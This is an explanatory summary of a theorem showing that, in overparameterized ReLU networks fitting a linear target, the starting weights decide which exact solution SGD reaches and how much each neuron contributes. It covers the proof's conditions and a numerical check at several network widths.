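### The start selects the solution

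When many perfect fits exist, the starting weights can determine which one SGD finds. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proved this for a linear target and Gaussian inputs. The theorem extends the two-neuron result of Tinaz and colleagues to every width. It applies when SGD trains both layers on one example at a time from a fixed dataset.

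With four or more neurons, infinitely many different networks compute the target exactly. For any direction u,

max(0, u·x) − max(0, −u·x) = u·x

so two such pairs, tilted by equal angles to either side of the target direction, can add up to the target. SGD cannot drift from one of these solutions to another, because its noise is zero at all of them.

From small starting weights, SGD still reaches the kind of solution found with two neurons, in which every neuron points along the target direction or opposite to it, depending on the sign of its output weight. The proof groups the steps into blocks, each long enough for the noise to average out and short enough that the weights barely move.

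The conditions are strict. To reach an error of order ε, the product of each neuron's output weight and the length of its input weight vector must start at order ε⁴, and the step size must be of order ε³, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on width and dimension. At least a quarter of the output weights must be positive and at least a quarter negative, and no neuron may start more than 120 degrees from its final direction. The guarantee holds up to a finite time and does not cover convergence if training continues.

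The start also determines how much each neuron contributes. Among neurons whose output weights have the same sign, a neuron's final share is proportional to

(|a| + c)²

where a is its starting output weight and c is the starting component of its input weights along its final direction. While the output is tiny, |a| + c grows at the same rate for every neuron, so the early ratios persist. Take two neurons whose output weights and input weight vectors all start with the same length. If one starts 60 degrees from its final direction and the other 90 degrees, they end up with 69% and 31% of the total.

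Tsikouras and colleagues checked the prediction in 20 dimensions, with 20 runs each for networks of 4, 16 and 64 neurons. The correlation between predicted and observed shares, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.948 at every width. The random order of the examples had little effect on the shares.
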